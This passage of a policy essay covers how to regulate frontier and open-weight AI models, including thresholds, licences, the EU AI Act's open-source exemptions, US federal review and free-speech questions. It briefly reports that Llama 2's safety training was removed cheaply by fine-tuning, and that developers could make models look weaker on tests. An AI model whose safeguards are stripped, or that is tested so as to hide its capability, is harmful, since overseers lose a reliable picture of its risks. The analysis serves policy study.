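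Spending is a better test than revenue for a young company. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised money in 2025 at a reported valuation of $32 billion with no product to sell. If such a company trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, the states would treat it as an ordinary frontier developer. It would not need a safety framework, regular reports on internal use or an audit, and it would need a transparency report only when it released the model. In New York and Illinois, the fines of up to $1 million for a first violation apply only to large developers (for Illinois, see the text from the Illinois General Assembly). A $1 billion spending rule would cover the start-up as soon as it planned to spend that much.

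Revenue thresholds also take effect late, because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. A company whose sales jump from $100 million to $2 billion in 2027 would count as a large developer only in 2028, and its models could have reached millions of people by then.

### Testing capability directly

Instead of relying on computing power or company size, legislators could regulate any model that passes a test of dangerous ability. But developers run most of the tests and choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Testing many versions privately lets a company choose the best score to publish.

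Unlike Meta, which wanted to look good, a company facing regulation might want its model to look weak. It could test the model without useful tools, stop after a few attempts or leave out a benchmark on which the model did too well. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties triggered regulation, developers would be discouraged from looking for them at all. The state laws reduce this incentive because they cover a developer whatever its tests find, although the developer may still have to take precautions if the tests reveal a danger. Illinois's auditors will be able to see unredacted documents, but their task is to check that the company complied with the law, not to retest the model's abilities.

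The federal government moved towards direct review in 2026. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which officials would get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

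This approach addresses some weaknesses of the proxies, because officials who have the model can run their own tests and allow it more computing time per answer, without relying on the developer's revenue or chosen benchmarks. But withdrawing a model is a blunt remedy. A university studying one of Anthropic's two models lost access for 19 days, as did a company selling a service built on it, though neither had done anything wrong.

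Developers also need to know which capabilities will trigger a review. In November 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not provide details of the framework. The threshold of 10^26 operations is crude, but a company can calculate whether a planned model will exceed it before buying any chips. If the criteria for a federal review stay secret, a company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model before learning that it is capable enough to be reviewed, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat competitors alike.

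Federal access to models 30 days before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face either, since OpenAI didn't intend to release the model mainly responsible. The federal reviews select models by capability, but they still begin only after a developer decides to release a model.

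## Open-weight models and restrictions on use

When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, customers lost access because the models ran only on computers that Anthropic owned or rented. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model this way, and its developer usually doesn't know who has a copy or why. A purpose-based rule for such models has to work through hosts, cloud providers and businesses, which a regulator can still find.

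### Who can see what a model is for

The number of users who go unobserved depends partly on the model's size. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 35 gigabytes of memory. Two good gaming graphics cards can hold that, so their owner can run the model offline. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, so most people who want to use it must rent a server or pay someone else to run it.

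Many companies host open-weight models for customers. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, explains in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that any company with servers can offer a model once its weights are public. Its examples include Amazon, Microsoft and the specialist firms Together AI and Fireworks. These hosts know more about a customer's purpose than the developer does.

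| Who | What they can usually see | What a rule could ask of them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that published the weights | Download counts | Tests and documentation before publication |
| Website that distributes the file | Accounts and downloads | Showing the terms of use and removing files |
| Host that runs the model for customers | Accounts, payments, prompts and answers | Refusing forbidden uses and keeping records |
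| Cloud provider that rents out chips | Accounts, payments and amount of computing | Checking who the customer is |
| Business that builds a product on the model | Its own product and customers | The same duties as for any other model |
| Person with a computer at home | Their own use, which nobody else sees | Very little until someone notices harm |

A cloud provider sees much less of how a model is used than a host does, because customers install the model themselves and the provider normally has no reason to read their data. To the provider, a fraud ring and a chemistry department may both look like customers who rent eight chips for a month.

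Developers can't rely on a model's refusals either. They train most chat models to decline dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain the model. In 2023 Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and two colleagues spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, and it kept its general abilities. The FCC could ask router makers to lock a few radio settings, but no one has found a dependable way to prevent people from modifying weights they have.

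A draft statute by Ball, who also co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by their spending, would make anyone who fine-tunes a model the developer of the new version, and therefore responsible for the changes. A regulator would still have to find that person, which is easy if they sell the new version but nearly impossible if they keep it at home.

### Licences that restrict purpose

Developers have tried to keep some control through licences, the terms on which they let others use their work.

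| Type of restriction | Example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | Meta's first LLaMA models (2023) | Any other use, and any user Meta hadn't approved |
| Non-commercial | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, from the Korean company Upstage | Use aimed mainly at commercial advantage or payment |
| List of banned uses | StarCoder, a model that writes computer code | Specified harmful uses |
| Number of users | Llama 2 and later Llama models | Use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, unless Meta agrees |

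Research-only and non-commercial terms depend on the operator's reason for using the model. Lists of banned uses mostly concern the field of application, and typically forbid uses such as surveillance or medical decision-making whether the operator is a company or a hobbyist.

Meta's threshold is closer to an entity-based rule. It applies to a handful of very large companies, which often publish their user numbers, so Meta can easily tell who needs its permission. The threshold is based on a company's users in the month before Meta released that version of the model, so a start-up that passes 700 million users a year later can keep using it. The clause stops Meta's largest rivals from using its work for free, but does little to prevent harm, since a company with 600 million users can do nearly as much damage as one with 800 million.

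Lists of banned uses are fairly common in model licences. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12.1% of the licensed models used one of the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which ban particular uses. Another 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences, which don't restrict what a model is used for.

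A licence is also weaker than a law. Usually only the developer can enforce it, so someone whose employer spies on her with a RAIL-licensed model can't sue for breach of the licence. A person who gets the weights from a friend may never have accepted the terms. It's also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because a computer sets their values during training.

### A leak and a military chatbot

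Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023. Universities, governments, charities and industrial laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta granted access case by case, for non-commercial research only. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. In June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta, concerned that people could use the model for spam, fraud, malware and harassment.

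Meta's restriction on who could have LLaMA had failed within days, but the ban on commercial use seems to have held better. That spring, researchers at Berkeley trained OpenLLaMA, an imitation of LLaMA that companies were free to use, and Together led a similar project called RedPajama. There would have been little demand for these if companies had been willing to build products on the leaked weights. A company has customers, investors and lawyers, and Meta could have sued it, while a hobbyist running LLaMA on her laptop had much less to fear. In July Meta released Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially.

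Meta's later licences came with a policy that banned military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no way to switch the chatbot off. It also argued that a single outdated model mattered little given how much China was investing in AI.

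Reuters could report on ChatBIT because the researchers had described it in a published paper. A military unit that didn't publish its work would probably have escaped notice. The paper doesn't show that the army used the chatbot in operations or gained much from Llama.

Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Its ban on military use now depended on which country's military was using the model. A company may make that distinction, but Meta could enforce it only against users whom it or a friendly court could reach.

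### How often restrictions disappear

Neither case shows how often ordinary users ignore a licence. Several studies have instead checked whether the stated licence still includes the restriction after others modify a model or build it into software.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about 2 million models on Hugging Face, compared the licences of models with those of the models they were based on. Licences tended to drift from restrictive to permissive. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models lists banned uses, but modified versions with a different licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard open-source licences with no such list.

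The restrictions fared even worse when programmers used the models in applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected data on 1.6 million models and searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for programs that used the more popular ones, finding 136,375 repositories. They could compare the two licences for 362,424 links between a model and a repository, and they counted violations in 128,568 of them (35.5%). In 84.9% of the violations, a program with a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific one, such as RAIL or Llama's. Only 0.4% of the programs that used models with AI-specific licences kept that type of licence, compared with 6.7% for non-commercial licences.

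In *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), the same group traced 232,270 complete chains from training data through model to application, involving 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. In the 87,639 chains where every link had a declared licence, AI-specific licences carried over in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder appeared in 321 applications with a known licence, and 314 of those licences omitted its terms.

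The results, 0.4% and 4.2%, differ by a factor of ten, probably because the studies used different samples. The later study could include only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and it drew its sample from the most popular models and datasets. A popular dataset or model also appears in many chains, so a few popular ones can move the average. Even at the higher figure, about 96% of the links lost the restriction.

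The 35.5% violation rate depends on how the researchers read the licences, and the 96% figure doesn't mean that 96% of programmers broke the law. They found that AI-specific licences commonly require an application to include the original terms, even if its own code has a different licence. When they applied a compatibility table from the European Commission, which doesn't account for such terms, the rate fell to 3.2%. A table from an earlier academic study gave 1.1%.

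Many of the labels may also be missing for an innocent reason. A programmer who puts an MIT licence on her repository may mean it to cover only the code she wrote. If her program downloads StarCoder from Hugging Face when it runs, the original terms are still on StarCoder's page there. The studies measured whether a restriction stayed on the label and didn't examine whether anyone used the software for surveillance.

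Most of the conflicts looked more like carelessness than deliberate attempts to get around the licences. Programmers could have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications found in the 2025 audit by choosing a different licence for their own work. But an omission can still make a restriction ineffective. Jewitt and colleagues describe an application called ai-gradio that can run SOLAR, the non-commercial model, but declares no licence of its own. A shopkeeper who installs the application gets no warning that she isn't allowed to use SOLAR in her business.

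Better labels would help the shopkeeper but would not have stopped the builders of ChatBIT. Software could pass the labels on automatically, as it already does for some ordinary open-source code.

### Open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives open-source developers some relief, on the theory that a published model is easier for others to examine. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption doesn't cover systems that are high-risk, fall under one of the bans or have transparency duties, such as a chatbot's duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. It therefore removes few duties, because the remaining systems had hardly any under the Act.

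Article 53(2) matters more, because it covers general-purpose models. Providers of these models normally have to write technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the models. An open-source provider is exempt from both duties if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data, because the weights don't show what the model was trained on or whether the provider respected copyright.

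A licence qualifies for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption only if it lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that a licence does not qualify if it restricts use to research or non-commercial purposes, or if it restricts use based on the number of users. Llama's licence, which has a threshold of 700 million users, would therefore not qualify. As a result, a developer who restricts use through a licence can face more paperwork than one who allows any use.

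According to the Act's recitals, a provider also loses the exemption by charging for the model or otherwise earning money from it, for example through technical support or a software platform. Collecting users' personal data can count as earning money from the model, unless the data serves only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Transactions between very small businesses don't count, and neither does just posting a model on a public site.

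The exemption could be difficult to apply to DeepSeek's R1. The company published the weights under the MIT licence, and the model is well below the European compute threshold for systemic risk, so it looks like a clear candidate. But DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own service. It could argue that customers pay for the computing and that the model is free to download. A regulator could answer that the service is a software platform through which DeepSeek earns money from the model. The user's purpose is irrelevant here, since a fraudster and a cancer researcher can download the same file.

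The Article 53(2) exemption does not apply to open-source models with systemic risk. Their providers must write the documentation, test the model and protect it against theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. According to the recitals, a provider may find it harder to comply after an open-source release. This is a good reason for stricter duties before publication, because a company can repair a fault in a hosted model for all its customers, while faulty copies of an open model remain in use.

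Some of these duties fit open models badly. Protecting weights against theft makes sense while a company is still testing them, but is pointless once anyone can download them. A provider can report an incident only if it hears about it, and nobody has to tell the provider what happened on a private computer.

### The American dispute of 2026

In August 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had exempted open-weight models made by US companies from its voluntary review of new frontier models. The review framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the exemption has an upper limit on capability.

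If the report is right, officials may review closed models, which their developers could withdraw within minutes, but not American open-weight models, which nobody could withdraw after release. The administration may have judged that American open models were too weak to need a review. It may also have wanted to help them compete with Chinese open models, which the Manhattan Institute calls the global default.

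The exemption followed a public quarrel in July. Masnick (2026), the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, writes that the US administration was considering banning or limiting open-weight models, mainly Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions against foreign companies that "stole" from American ones by distillation. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just impressed many users, and American officials claimed that its makers had distilled it from Anthropic's Fable 5. Masnick doubts this, partly because Fable 5 had been available for only a short time.

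The chip maker Nvidia organised an open letter in defence of open weights. The letter argued that open models let many organisations build on advanced AI, which creates competition and lowers prices. It added that customers can control their own data and avoid depending on a single supplier. OpenAI and Google didn't sign at first but joined within days. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open weights, since every company that runs its own model needs chips.

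Anthropic didn't sign. It said it opposed a ban on open-weight models, but Masnick, a critic of its position, argues in his headline that it "just wants to ban everything that makes them good." He is just as scornful of the complaints about distillation, and points out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. The company sells access to its own models, so limits on free competitors would help its business.

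The case for treating open models more strictly is reasonable, even if some who make it have a commercial interest. Developers can't monitor downloaded copies for misuse, fix them or stop users from removing their safeguards. According to the Manhattan Institute, independent tests also found the leading Chinese open models much easier to prompt into breaking their safety rules than American ones. But that finding concerns particular models, and an American open model could be just as easy to misuse after being retrained.

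Masnick responds that restrictions in the United States would leave Chinese models available and lead the rest of the world to build on them. He compares open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. His argument is strong against an American ban on American models, but weaker against a required test before publication, because a developer whose model passes can still publish it.

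The Manhattan Institute proposed such a test as part of a bargain. The leading AI companies want Congress to let them cooperate against theft and security threats without breaking competition law. In return, the institute would require companies that use this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Businesses could then plan around American models. The proposal relies on the evaluations to prevent the release of models that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, and doesn't take into account who will use the models or why.

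### The SAFE AI Act draft

Congress has begun to consider broader rules. On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. They released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to a notice from Targeted News Service.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes a bill that would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work, with civil penalties for violations. Maloy says outsiders would check the companies' work. The government could use emergency powers to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not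 a ceiling", because states could adopt stronger protections.

These duties fall on companies that build frontier models, and the sponsors' announcement mentions neither open weights nor the user's purpose. A safety framework and an outside check could work for an open model if the developer had to complete them before releasing it. Maloy wants companies to show "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use", and an open model can be in wide use within hours of its release.

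The emergency power would achieve much less. An official could order the developer to take down the file and American hosts to stop running the model. Business customers would probably lose access quickly, but private users and foreign hosts would keep their copies, so an order meant to prevent a cyberattack would mostly stop people who weren't planning one.

Howard warned about developers' liability when he argued against California's SB 1047. His warning would also apply to the SAFE AI Act if a developer that followed its framework were still liable for a stranger's misuse. Companies operating nationwide may also dislike the freedom the act gives states, because they would have to keep up with both federal and state rules. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking comments, so these provisions may change before the bill is introduced.

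### Is publishing weights free speech?

Any American law that requires approval before publication may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which officials block publication instead of punishing it afterwards. A developer could argue that posting weights is publishing, and that requiring a licence to do so is like requiring one to print a newspaper.

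The closest precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but American arms export rules required a licence. He sued, and a district court agreed that his source code was speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that the appeals court didn't extend this protection to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs directly. The case set no binding precedent, because the appeals court withdrew its ruling to rehear the case and the government then relaxed the export rules.

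Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A programmer can read an algorithm and learn from it, while weights are billions of numbers that mainly control what a computer does. Mark and Scher both work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Scher's, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that such AI could cause human extinction.

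Their conclusion isn't certain. Some researchers do study weights directly to find out how a model arrives at its answers. A court might also accept that weights are partly speech and still uphold a restriction. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that code can be speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program for copying encrypted DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed.

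Developers also have trouble keeping their legal arguments consistent. If weights contain no human expression, both the free-speech argument for publishing them and the copyright claim behind many restrictive licences are weak. A company that defends its licence by calling the weights a creative work therefore strengthens the free-speech argument for other companies that want to publish weights without permission.

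Mark and Scher think an approval system could survive even if the First Amendment applies, as long as it has proper procedures. The Supreme Court set out such safeguards in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban, and the court had to rule promptly. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends these protections for any licensing system. This seems wise, as they would also protect developers against an official who used vague safety concerns to delay a company he disliked.

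A ban on publishing AI research would be harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only if publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

Academic work has the best claim to free-speech protection, so legislators might require approval only for commercial releases. This would make the law easier to defend in court but much less useful, because a university could publish a dangerous model for research and a criminal could immediately download it. A similar conflict makes it unclear whether scientists in the EU lose their exemption by publishing. Legislators would avoid much of the free-speech problem by regulating companies that run a model for paying customers, since running a model is more a service than a publication.

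### Which purpose rules can work

A purpose-based rule works for open-weight models when the user must deal openly with other people. A company that uses an open model to choose job applicants has to advertise vacancies, employ staff and answer complaints. A regulator can inspect its hiring process even if the model's developer has never heard of the company. The caution over the leaked LLaMA suggests that many businesses will respect such a rule if breaking it could cost them money.

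Hosts can also roughly enforce rules about purpose. A host that sees a customer ask for thousands of messages in the name of a bank can close the account and report it. It will make mistakes, because a security company might order the same messages to train the bank's employees. The rule could require more evidence in such cases, such as a letter from the bank. Honest customers would have to give up some privacy, and those who minded could run a model on their own computers instead.

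A fraudster turned away by a company that hosts open-weight models can rent chips, use a host in another country or buy a gaming computer. Stricter rules for hosts will therefore stop some casual misuse, but they may also push more determined users to places where nobody keeps records. The largest models are an exception for now because few people can run them at home, but this will matter less as smaller models become more capable.

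Regulators lose little by reducing paperwork for hobbyists and researchers, because they couldn't inspect most private computers anyway and a duty to register each downloaded model would mainly burden people honest enough to comply. But the exemption should cover only the paperwork, so that courts can still punish a hobbyist who uses a model at home to make sexual images of his neighbour.

Punishment afterwards is a poor remedy if one person can do enormous damage before anyone notices. If an open model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, neither a licence that forbade this use nor a duty on hosts would stop someone working alone at home. Suppliers of synthetic DNA might still refuse to sell the person the material, whatever purpose the person gave. The other way to prevent the harm is to require testing before a developer publishes a model's weights, which would be regulation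 by capability. An American testing requirement would not cover models that foreign companies publish abroad, which Americans could download just as easily.
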